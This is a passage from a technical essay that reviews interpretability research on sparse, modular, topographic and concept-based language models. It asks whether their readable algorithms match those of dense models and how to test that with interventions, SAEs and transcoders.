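With these numbers, the model would miss a nested list of only 14 tokens. The real model handles longer ones, and the notes on Gao's talk offer an explanation. Attention can average values but not sum them, so the model approximates a sum with a sink that counts as, say, 100 extra tokens. The output is then b/(n + 100), which changes much less when a list grows from 10 tokens to 40.

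We can work out how much this helps. Suppose lists range from n₁ to n₂ tokens and the sink counts as s tokens. A single threshold can separate flat lists from nested ones only if the shortest flat list gives a lower value than the longest nested list:

1/(n₁ + s) < 2/(n₂ + s), which simplifies to n₂ < 2n₁ + s

If the shortest list has 10 tokens, the longest must have fewer than 20 without a sink, or fewer than 120 with a sink worth 100. Dilution still happens with the sink, but at longer list lengths.

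### The same failure in dense models

Gao and colleagues also report that "this attack", which in context clearly means dilution, works on dense models. They don't report trying the stray brackets on dense models. They describe the dense models only as "similarly capable" and give no failure rates for them. They added the claim about dense models after the version that OpenAI released in November 2025.

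The result is still impressive because the researchers read a mechanism from a sparse model's weights, worked out an unusual way for it to fail, and found the same failure in models trained without the sparsity constraint. They conclude that the failure isn't due to a quirk of weight-sparse models, which is a fair reading if the effect in dense models is reasonably strong.

The dense models may still count brackets differently. A shared failure supports a shared mechanism only to the extent that other mechanisms would be unlikely to cause it, and any transformer is prone to dilution. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among tokens, so extra tokens can weaken its output even if it isn't taking a simple average.

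A dense model could fail on long lists just as the sparse model does, but with a different algorithm that never counts brackets. For example, an early layer might mark any open bracket that directly follows another, as at the start of `[[1, 2], [3, 4`. A later head attends to the marked bracket, and the model predicts `]]` if that bracket gets more than half of the head's attention. If the marked bracket has an attention score of 4 and every other token has a score of 0, then in a list of 10 tokens the bracket gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 55/(55 + 9) = 86% of the attention. In a list of 100 tokens it gets only 55/(55 + 99), or 36%, and the model wrongly predicts `]`.

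A stray bracket in a comment affects the two mechanisms differently. It raises the average, so it causes errors in a model that counts by averaging. Because it doesn't directly follow another bracket, the searching model leaves it unmarked and is largely unaffected. Testing the comment attack on the dense models would therefore be more informative than dilution, and it wouldn't require looking inside them. But several heads might each take a different kind of average and make errors on the same comment, so a successful attack would still leave some doubt.

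To settle the question, researchers would need to find the dense model's counterpart to channel 1249. It would probably be a direction in the residual stream rather than a single channel, and a bridge between the two models might suggest where to look. They could vary the number of open brackets (b) and the length of the text (n) separately, and look for a direction whose activation follows b/n. Two brackets in 20 tokens should give the same value as four in 40, and half the value of two in 10. These predictions would need some adjustment if the heads use sinks.

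Finding such a direction would not show that the dense model counts by averaging. A dense model has many heads that attend broadly, so its activations may contain the average even if the model never uses it to close lists. The researchers would therefore have to test whether changing the activation changes the prediction. They could take a long nested list that the model wrongly closes with `]`, and raise the activation along this direction to the value it has for a short nested list. The prediction should switch to `]]` if the model counts by averaging, and hardly change if it searches for a marked bracket.

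A positive result would show that the dense model uses the average, but not that it computes and applies the average as the sparse model does. To check that, researchers could apply the test that Olah and colleagues proposed and follow the weights from the embedding of `[`, through the averaging heads, to a later head that acts as a threshold. They would have to add up the contributions of all the heads involved before comparing the two models, since a dense model could easily use a dozen heads for what the sparse model does mainly in one.

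## The view that the constraint changes the algorithm

Two models can share a failure on long lists and still use different algorithms, and there is a general reason to expect that sparse and dense models might. The argument has four steps:

1. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well.
2. Training tends to arrive at a setting that is cheap, given the penalties, limits and optimiser in use.
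3. A new constraint, such as a cap on nonzero weights, changes which settings are cheap.
4. A readable network may therefore have learned a method that its dense counterpart did not.

Few people would dispute the first step, and the third is the purpose of sparse training. Gao and colleagues write that their constraint discourages a model from spreading a concept over several residual channels or using more neurons than it needs. But the conclusion is only that the methods "may" differ, and how much this matters depends on whether the constraint changes the algorithm's steps or only the components that carry them out.

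### When only the basis changes

A layer that multiplies each of eight numbers by its own factor has an 8-by-8 matrix with the factors on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so only 8 of its 64 weights are nonzero. If we describe the same numbers in a rotated coordinate system, or basis, the layer does the same thing, but generally all 64 weights are nonzero.

For example, a matrix that scales its two inputs by 3 and 1 has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each output now depends on both inputs, but the matrix still performs two separate scalings. It triples any vector along (1, 1) and leaves any vector along (1, −1) unchanged.

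With a cap of 8 weights, training has to produce the diagonal version. Without a cap, nothing in training favors that version over any of the rotated ones. Both the diagonal matrix and the dense one apply eight separate scalings, so the constraint has changed the implementation but not the algorithm, and someone who reads the diagonal matrix still learns something true about the dense one.

This harmless case fits the residual stream of a dense model better than it fits MLP neurons. One can rotate the residual stream freely, but an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the layer computes.

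### When the intermediate variables change

Suppose a network has to add eight inputs. One neuron can do this with 8 weights, all equal to 1. If no neuron may have more than two inputs, the network needs a tree of 7 neurons with 14 weights. Four neurons each add a pair of inputs, two more each add a pair of those sums, and the last adds the remaining two sums.

For the inputs 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, the direct network computes 31 in one step. The tree first computes 4, 5, 14 and 8, then 9 and 22, and then 31. The two networks give the same output for every input, but the direct network doesn't compute the tree's six partial sums. A researcher who had studied only the tree would have the wrong idea of how the direct network works.

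She might even think she had found the partial sums in the direct network. The sum of the first two inputs is a linear function of that network's input activations, so a linear map can recover it even though the network never computes it. Intervening on the networks would reveal the difference. Changing the tree's 22 to 0 changes its output to 9, while the direct network has no corresponding activation.

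Whether this happens depends on the kind of constraint. A cap on the total number of weights would still favour the direct sum, which needs 8 weights rather than 14. Gao and colleagues' rule is closer to such a cap, because it limits the number of nonzero weights in each matrix but not in each neuron. So we should not expect weight-sparse training to break up a sum just because it has many inputs.

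A cap on total weights can still lead a model to form new intermediate variables when several neurons use the same quantity. If ten neurons each add the same eight inputs, they use 80 weights. Computing the sum once in a separate neuron and passing it to all ten takes only 18 weights, eight to compute the sum and ten to pass it on. A sparse model might therefore have a neuron for a quantity that a dense model computes ten times, each time as part of a larger sum.

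### Locality-trained networks

Liu and colleagues call their method for training local networks Brain-Inspired Modular Training. In an ordinary layer, one can reorder the neurons, along with their weights, without affecting the outputs or the usual penalties. Training therefore has no reason to put neurons that work together close to each other. Liu and colleagues' penalty on long connections gives it one. Training minimises

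L = L_pred + λ · Σ d|w|

Here L_pred is the prediction error, w is a weight, d is the length of its connection, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases add a similar term. In most of the experiments, the length is the horizontal distance between two neurons plus the gap between their layers. Without the horizontal distance, this would be the common L1 penalty, which favours small and zero weights but not short connections.

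This penalty can favour the tree over the direct sum. Suppose the eight inputs are one unit apart and all weights are 1. Connecting every input to a single neuron in the middle takes 16 units of horizontal wiring, while the tree takes 12, because it adds neighbours together before sending the result further. But the tree also has six more connections, each of which has to cross the gap between two layers:

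| Gap between layers | Cost of direct sum | Cost of tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 + 2 = 18 | 12 + 3.5 = 15.5 |
| 1 | 16 + 8 = 24 | 12 + 14 = 26 |

The cheaper algorithm thus depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the task.

Gradual weight updates can leave a network stuck with long connections. So every 200 steps, the method takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with another neuron in its layer if this reduces the penalty. A swap changes only the implementation, because the network still computes the same values in different places. Any change to the algorithm would come from the penalty's effect on later weight updates.

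Liu and colleagues tested the method on formulas with a known structure, and the networks often contained the quantities a person would use. In a network that computed √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), one layer had a single active neuron, whose value closely followed the expression under the square root. Another network, which output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², had a layer with three active neurons, one for each square. These two networks had errors about 11 and 8 times those of networks trained without the method, though still small.

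The circuit for an operation also varied with the rest of the task. Liu and colleagues found that one of their networks squared a number using a single neuron plus a multiple of the input, while another, trained with the same method, did it by feeding two neurons into a third.

#### Modular addition and permutations

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 = 11 when the modulus is 59. Liu and colleagues' network learned this task perfectly and had three separate modules. In two of them, the embeddings of the 59 numbers formed a circle, and in the third they formed a bow tie.

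Earlier studies had found circles in ordinary networks, but only after using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. In the locality-trained network, the circles lined up with individual neurons. This looks like the harmless case, in which a constraint makes an existing structure easier to see.

The role of the modules is less clear. Removing any one of the three cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This large drop suggests that each module narrows down the answer and that the network needs all three to identify it. Liu and colleagues compare the process to majority voting, but if each module were reliable on its own, the other two should still produce the right answer. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the network without the penalty combines its circles in the same way.

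Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights also noticeably changed the final connections near the output. Two networks trained with the same penalty can therefore differ, so comparing one locality-trained network with one ordinary network would not be enough to show the penalty's effect.

The permutation task gives a stronger hint that a constraint can change what a network represents. Four objects can be reordered in 24 ways, and the network had to work out the result of doing one reordering after another. One standard way to represent each reordering is as a 3-by-3 matrix, which has nine entries. The trained network had nine active embedding neurons, which seemed to match those entries.

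The embeddings matched the matrices only in number. The best linear map Liu and colleagues found from the matrices to the embeddings left 56% of the embeddings' squared size unexplained. Part of the reason is that one neuron is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. This makes it the determinant of the matrix, which is not a linear function of the entries. The learned embedding was also sparser than the three versions of the matrix representation they measured, and they conjecture that the network combined several representations to achieve this. A sparsity penalty could plausibly change the algorithm in this way, but attributing the result to the penalty would require the same analysis of unpenalised networks.

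A small transformer trained with the locality penalty provides a similar hint. It had to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new input. Earlier work had found that ordinary transformers store the slope linearly, but in this one, pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues had also simplified the earlier task and removed the model's normalisation layers, so the penalty isn't the only possible explanation.

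#### Comparisons with unconstrained networks

Liu and colleagues compared the loss, accuracy and connection diagrams of networks trained with and without their method, but none of these identifies the algorithm a network uses. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) extracted circuits from five networks that classify handwritten digits. One was trained with the full method, one with no penalty, and three with parts of the method.

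To find neurons that detect closed loops, Nainani copied activations from images of an 8 into the network as it processed a 3, and kept the neurons that moved the output most towards an 8. This circuit's output differed from the full network's by an average of 1.3 with the full method, 2.3 with an L1 penalty alone, and 8.9 with no penalty. For straight lines, the difference was almost the same with the full method (1.33) as with the L1 penalty alone (1.38). Most of the benefit seems to come from small weights rather than short connections.

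Nainani treats a close match between a circuit's output and the network's as a sign that the circuit implements the network's algorithm. But each comparison is between a circuit and the network it came from, so it doesn't show whether two networks detect loops in the same way.

### Networks trained to form clusters

A more direct way to get a modular model is to choose the groups in advance and penalise connections between them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide each layer's neurons into equal groups, called clusters, and measure the share of squared weight that stays within them:

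C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training then rewards high values of C. With k clusters, C is about 1/k for random connections and 1 for fully separate clusters.

The score depends on the basis. If we put each coordinate in its own cluster, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) scores 1. Its rotated version, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), scores 8/10, although it performs the same two scalings along different axes. A matrix that reads from the residual stream may therefore score low even if its computation is quite modular in another basis.

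Golechha and colleagues found little separation in an image classifier trained in the ordinary way. The best two clusters they could find scored only about 0.6 for separation, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. When they rewarded separation among four clusters during training, the clusters specialised. One cluster could recognise deer on its own, for example, and the network could no longer recognise them without it. But the researchers chose the number of clusters and rewarded their separation, so we can't infer that an ordinary network processes deer and trucks separately.

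They also pruned both classifiers for each type of image. On average, the ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters than the other's. As with the smaller circuits of sparse language models, the difference in size doesn't show whether the steps differ.

Golechha and colleagues do compare algorithms in one case. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition until every component was completely clusterable, and it still solved the task. They conclude that it learned the same algorithm earlier researchers had found in an ordinary transformer. Their evidence is that both models' embeddings rely on similar patterns of frequencies, which means both place the numbers on circles.

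This is evidence for a shared representation, but it doesn't show what the model does with the circles. Two known algorithms, the clock and the pizza, start from circular embeddings but combine them differently. To show that the algorithm is also shared, the researchers would need to examine the later steps.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small with and without the reward. Most predictions needed only one or two of the four clusters when the model was trained with the reward, while a large fraction needed three or four when it was not. Both models started from the same weights and trained on the same text, so they are well matched. The comparison shows that the reward concentrated the computation in fewer clusters, but not whether the steps of the computation remained the same.

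### Topographic language models

Some newer language models borrow another feature of brains, where neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, place the outputs of each attention and MLP layer on a 28-by-28 grid. For each layer, they add the penalty

SL = ½ · (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists the correlation between each pair of units' activations, and d lists the inverse of the distance between the two units. The penalty is low when nearby units have similar activations and distant ones don't. Unlike Liu and colleagues' penalty, it doesn't apply to the weights, so the model can still connect everything to everything.

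The trained model developed clusters of units that responded to nouns or to verbs. Rathi and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty and compared the two on prediction, language benchmarks and fit to brain recordings. The topographic model's loss was slightly higher (3.075, against 2.966), so it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. It did slightly worse on a grammar benchmark and about as well on the other measures. These comparisons cover what the models do and how closely their activations resemble the brain's, but not the steps they use to predict the next word.

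Two related projects also report little loss of performance. *Topoformer* (2025) limits which units in a transformer's attention layers can connect, and *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) adds a spatial penalty to vision and language models. It also reports that the resulting models' representations have fewer dimensions, so the penalty seems to do more than rearrange neurons.

To separate these effects, researchers could train an ordinary model and then rearrange its units on the grid to make neighbours as similar as possible. Rearranging the units can't change the algorithm. If it produced clusters as clear as TopoLM's, the penalty might have changed little except the layout. If it didn't, the penalty must also have changed what the units represent, and might have changed the algorithm too.

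### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

If a readable network uses a different algorithm, the difference may appear only on unusual inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related problem when they simplified trained models. They trained small transformers to predict the right type of closing bracket in sequences with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting.

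The researchers then simplified the queries and keys in the second attention layer by keeping only the few directions that captured most of their variation. With four directions kept, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token. It matched the original on every test except nesting deeper than any in the training data, where it did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either less or more capable than it is.

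Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java code. The simplified versions were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for tasks that require a precise rule, such as repeating an earlier name. In one case, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language.

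Part of the explanation is that the directions with the most variation may not be the ones a model needs for difficult inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example. When the researchers kept only two directions in a network's activations, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on a hard one until they kept at least four.

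These results raise a concern about sparse models but don't test them directly. Friedman and colleagues made their simplified models by discarding parts of the originals, whereas a weight-sparse model learns the whole task. It may handle unusual inputs well, but differently from a dense model. The results do show that agreement on ordinary text, such as the similar token losses of sparse and dense models, is a poor guide to agreement on other inputs.

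The bracket models also provide some support for shared motifs. Friedman and colleagues report that the first layer of their model attended broadly to compute nesting depth, much as Gao and colleagues' sparse model averages over open brackets. The second layer then used the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. The sparse model didn't need this step because it only had to distinguish flat lists from nested ones. The similarity is suggestive, but Friedman and colleagues inferred the mechanism partly from low-dimensional pictures of the model's activations, and their paper warns about this kind of simplification.

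### Simplicity in dense training

One reply is that dense training also favours simple solutions. Friedman and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that training effectively simplifies large networks even without an explicit penalty, which would help explain why they generalise well. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* found that trained networks were often easier to divide into groups of neurons than networks with random weights. If dense training already favours the simplest algorithm, a sparsity constraint might make that algorithm easier to read without changing it.

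However, the two kinds of training may favour different kinds of simplicity. Many researchers train dense models with weight decay, which favours a small sum of squared weights. Suppose two inputs always have the same value in the training data, and the network has to output that value. It could read one input with a weight of 1, or both with weights of 0.5. A cap on the number of nonzero weights favours the first option, while weight decay favours the second because its sum of squares is 0.5 rather than 1.

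Both networks are simple and fit the training data perfectly. But if the inputs are 1 and 0 on new data, the second network outputs 0.5, while the first outputs 1 or 0 depending on which input it reads. A shared bias toward simplicity makes sparse and dense models more likely to use the same algorithm, but doesn't guarantee it.

Golechha and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary training favors modular wiring only weakly, if at all. Their ordinary image classifier was barely more clusterable than chance, although some networks, such as the one trained on modular addition, can be completely clusterable and still solve their task.

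Researchers could test the argument by tightening a constraint in small steps, with several random starts at each step, and identifying the intermediate variables that affect the output when changed. If the constraint affects only the basis, the same variables should persist while the number of neurons that carry each one falls. If it changes the algorithm, some variables should appear or disappear, as the partial sums do in the tree example when the layers move closer together.

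## The view that constrained models are useful whether or not they resemble dense ones

A readable network can be useful even if its constraint made it learn a different algorithm from the one a dense model would learn. Researchers who already know the network's parts can use it as a test bed to check whether an interpretability method finds them. People can also use the network in place of an opaque model, in which case they only need to understand the network itself. But a test bed still has to resemble dense models in one respect, because a method that works on it is of little use unless it also works on dense models.

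### A language model with known parts

Interpretability methods are hard to check because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. If a sparse autoencoder lists 10,000 features for a dense model, researchers can't tell which of them the model uses. Toy models with hand-made tasks, such as modular addition, have a known answer, but they don't process ordinary language.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model to fill this gap. It has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream rather than the usual four. At each token, a rule called TopK keeps the eight largest activations in the layer and sets the others to zero. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight terms:

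y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈v₈

Each a is one neuron's activation, and each v is that neuron's value vector, the weights through which it writes to the stream. Researchers can read all 8,192 value vectors directly from the model, so they know what a method should find.

Despite its name, the Sparse Transformer is a dense model with activation sparsity, because almost all its weights are nonzero. The comparison models have no limit on how many neurons are active, so "unrestricted" is a clearer name for them than "dense".

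To measure readability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 new texts activated it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.866 for the Sparse Transformer and 0.605 for an unrestricted model with the same loss. An unrestricted model with as many neurons as the Sparse Transformer scored 0.667, so most of the improvement comes from the sparsity rather than the extra width. The test measures how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, but not what the neuron does to the output.

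The sparsity has a price. Across 35 models with different widths and limits, the loss was roughly

L = 1.696 / (M^0.038 · K^0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per dimension of the stream and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Starting from no limit at all, the price is higher. The unrestricted model with the same loss as the Sparse Transformer has 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many.

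The researchers also extracted small circuits. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Keeping 11 MLP neurons on and setting all the others to zero preserved 95% of this probability. Switching off only those 11 preserved 20% of it, so other neurons can partly produce the prediction. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the original probability, and the median was 12.

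These circuits meet a lower standard than those Leo Gao's team extracted from weight-sparse models, because each explains a single prompt rather than a whole task and the count leaves out attention heads. The model also has only 40 active MLP neurons at each token, so its circuits could hardly be large. Unrestricted models may not need many more neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in an ordinary language model. The tasks and models vary too much for us to attribute the difference in circuit size to TopK.

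### Testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Korznikov and colleagues used the known value vectors to compare two popular tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector from a few features in its long list. A transcoder also builds its output from a few features, but it starts from what went into the layer and has to produce what came out. Leaving out constant offsets, the two are:

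- SAE: ŷ = D · TopK(E · y)
- transcoder: ŷ = D · TopK(E · x)

Here x is the MLP layer's input and y is its output. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to bring ŷ close to y. Each column of D is the direction of one learned feature.

The researchers trained both tools on the middle layer, with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, to match the layer itself. For each true value vector, they found the column of D with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, corresponding to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees, so even the transcoder was some way from full recovery. Using 8,192 random directions instead would give an average of roughly 0.24.

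The SAE still rebuilt the layer's output well, with a normalised error of 0.038 (against 0.010 for the transcoder). So a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a tool has found the right features.

A case with two neurons shows how this can happen. Neuron 1 writes along v₁, neuron 2 writes along a perpendicular direction v₂, and neuron 2 is never more active than neuron 1. The output 3v₁ + v₂ equals 2v₁ + (v₁ + v₂). An SAE can therefore reconstruct every output exactly using v₁ and v₁ + v₂ as its features. The strength of the first feature is the amount of v₁ minus the amount of v₂, which the SAE can compute from the output.

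A transcoder has to compute that difference from the layer's input, which can give the wrong output. If the two neurons have values of 3 and −5 before the ReLU, the ReLU turns the second into zero and the output is 3v₁. But 3 minus −5 is 8, so a transcoder with the wrong pair of features would produce 8v₁, and training would push it towards the right pair. Korznikov and colleagues similarly explain, in general terms, that an SAE can settle on directions that are convenient for reconstruction but that the layer doesn't use.

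Part of the transcoder's advantage might come from having the same form as the layer it imitates, since it could in principle copy the layer's weights. To check this, the researchers varied the number of active features and the rule for selecting them. The transcoder stayed ahead every time, for example by 0.661 to 0.378 with four active features. All these variants still resemble the test bed's MLP more than a layer with hundreds of active neurons, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to such a layer.

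The scoring also assumes that the neurons are the right features. If the model represented one concept with two neurons that always fired together, the scoring would penalize an SAE for finding that concept.

### Compressing the sparse layer

Under the superposition hypothesis, a dense layer is a compressed sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues deliberately compressed a sparse layer by distillation. They trained a student MLP, with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many are active, to give the same output as the Sparse Transformer's middle MLP for the same input. The student's normalised error was 0.078.

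For each teacher neuron, they averaged the activation of every student neuron over the tokens where the teacher neuron was active, then scaled the averages to add up to 1. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical student neuron. For example, one student neuron mixed body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

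Most of the gap between 20 and 150 follows from the sizes of the two layers, though Korznikov and colleagues call it the expected signature of superposition. If each of 8,192 teacher neurons pairs with 20 student neurons, there are about 164,000 pairs, or 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. The figure of 20 is more informative, because a student that spread each teacher neuron evenly over its whole layer would need about 820 neurons to reach 80%.

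They also tried to predict each student neuron's weights from a weighted average of the teacher's. The prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the real weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairing. The relationship is clear, but a similarity of 0.60 accounts for only 36% (0.6²) of the squared length of the weight vector, so they go too far in concluding that a student neuron is a linear combination of the features it encodes.

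It is also unclear whether ordinary training produces the same kind of superposition. We know the student is based on a sparse network because the researchers trained it to imitate one. An ordinary model has no sparse teacher, so the experiment shows what superposition would look like if the hypothesis were true, but doesn't show that the hypothesis is true.

The student was also trained with squared error, which penalises a mistake of a given size equally in every direction. Next-token training penalises a mistake only as far as it worsens the prediction, so an ordinary layer might drop features that the student has to keep. The rest of the network stayed fixed during distillation, whereas in ordinary training all the layers adjust to one another.

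Teacher neurons that often fired together had more similar sets of student neurons than those that rarely did. This seems to differ from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where overlap works best for features that are rarely active together. Some of the similarity comes from the measure, because the averages for two neurons that often fire together cover some of the same tokens.

A more direct test is already possible. Korznikov and colleagues released 35 models, including the unrestricted one with 1,024 neurons per layer, which was trained to predict the next token on the same stories in the same order. The pairing measure needs only the activations of two models on the same text, so researchers could apply it to this model without distillation. The student would look like a fair stand-in for an ordinary layer if about 20 of the unrestricted model's neurons again accounted for 80%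 of each sparse neuron, but not if it took several hundred.

### Whether methods carry over to ordinary models

A method that works on the Sparse Transformer may fail on a model whose features are arranged differently. In the Sparse Transformer, each feature has its own neuron and its own direction, and only eight are active at once. An ordinary model may spread a feature over many neurons, keep hundreds active, or need several directions for one feature, as when a network places numbers on a circle. As a test bed, the Sparse Transformer therefore leaves out the difficulties that make special methods necessary for dense models.

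The known answer also covers only the MLP neurons. In each layer, 8,192 value vectors share a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so they still overlap once written there. The attention heads are also unconstrained, so a tool for reading the residual stream or the attention layers can't be scored against the known value vectors.

A method's failure on the test bed is more informative than its success. SAEs assume that an activation is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list. This is exactly true of this layer's output, yet they still recovered the vectors poorly. They are unlikely to do better where the assumption holds only approximately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites two other findings against them: SAEs with different random seeds learn different features, and random baselines match trained SAEs on some standard tests. The transcoder's success is weaker evidence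 because it may depend on conditions that ordinary models don't meet.

Researchers could test how much the transcoder's lead depends on the limit on active neurons by repeating the comparison on the models with 16, 32 and 64 active neurons. If the lead shrinks steadily as the limit loosens, there would be little reason to expect one in an unrestricted model.

### Rudin's case for replacing opaque models

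Replacing a model avoids this problem, because no method has to transfer from one model to another. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that people should use interpretable models for decisions about bail, medical care and similar matters, instead of explaining opaque ones.

She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. An explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then compute the same thing as the original, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

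An explanation that always matches a model's predictions may still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so it could help predict COMPAS's output even if COMPAS used only those two factors. Similarly, a readable network can match a dense network's behaviour without using the same algorithm.

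The argument applies to some interpretability tools more than others. An SAE is an imitation in Rudin's sense. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) replaced a small GPT-2 model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on web text rose from 22.83 to 31.60. A circuit made of the model's own neurons and weights is not an imitation, though it may still misrepresent how the whole model works.

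Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results mattered more, because it led her team to correct errors in the data.

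These cases involve structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age, and Rudin limits her strongest claims to data of this kind. Text doesn't come with a short list of such features, so we can't tell from her examples whether a readable language model can be competitive.

### Language models built to be readable

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey attempts to build intrinsically interpretable models. They apply the term to models whose readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing those parts changes the answer. Some designs limit which neurons are active or divide the model into modules. Others tie the model's internal variables to concepts that people recognise.

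In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied the TopK rule to the output of every layer except the last two, keeping 64 of up to 2,048 numbers. Individual neurons became much more selective about which words activated them. But in the largest model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, where random guessing would give about 25%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the rule does not materially degrade performance. Scores held up on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, but both versions of the model were close to chance.

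MoE-X, Yang and colleagues' model, had better results. It is a mixture of experts whose router favors the experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons. The small version had a perplexity of 19.42 on web text, against 22.83 for a small GPT-2, and descriptions of its neurons were about as accurate as descriptions of an SAE's features. However, it uses 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 uses 124 million, so a fairer comparison is with an ordinary mixture of experts of the same size, which scored 18.36. At the medium size, MoE-X did better than the ordinary version, with 14.78 against 15.43, so the loss in performance from making the model readable appears small.

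Yang and colleagues also tested earlier designs by training models on chess games and measuring how well the models' neurons matched facts about the board. SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons more interpretable, scored 0.306, below the 0.356 of a standard GPT-2 design. This suggests that a design with a theoretical reason to make models more readable may not do so.

#### Steerling-8B

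The most ambitious attempt is an 8-billion-parameter model from a company of the same name as its team, Guide Labs. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced it in February as the first model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to training data. (The last of these is a search for similar training texts, not a measurement of which texts caused the output.)

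*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how it works. Just before the final matrix, the model replaces its hidden state with a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + r

The first part, k, combines directions for known concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000 with plain-language labels. The second, u, combines directions for unlabeled concepts that the model formed in training. The third, r, is the remainder. Because the final matrix is linear, the score for each possible token splits exactly into one contribution from each concept plus one from the remainder. If "sports" contributes 2.1 to the score for "goal", deleting that concept at this point lowers the score by 2.1. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each score.

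On average, concepts make up 88% of the total size of these contributions, but the share a person can read is smaller because some of the concepts are unlabelled. A label can also be incomplete, as when a direction labelled "sports" carries hidden information about gender. The split also covers only the last step. An 8-billion-parameter transformer computes the concepts, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explicitly does not claim that people can understand all of it. Finding out why "sports" was active still requires interpreting a dense network.

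Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B and averaged 57.8%. Each used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B's result is respectable, but because training compute differed, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept module.

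The company addressed that question by training smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. It reports that the module shifts the exponents of the scaling laws by a small fixed amount, and concludes that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. But a fixed difference in an exponent means that the relative gap in loss does grow with compute. If the exponent is worse by 0.001, for example, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the readable model's loss another 0.7% worse relative to the other model's, though a penalty of this size would be easy to accept.

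### Models already in use

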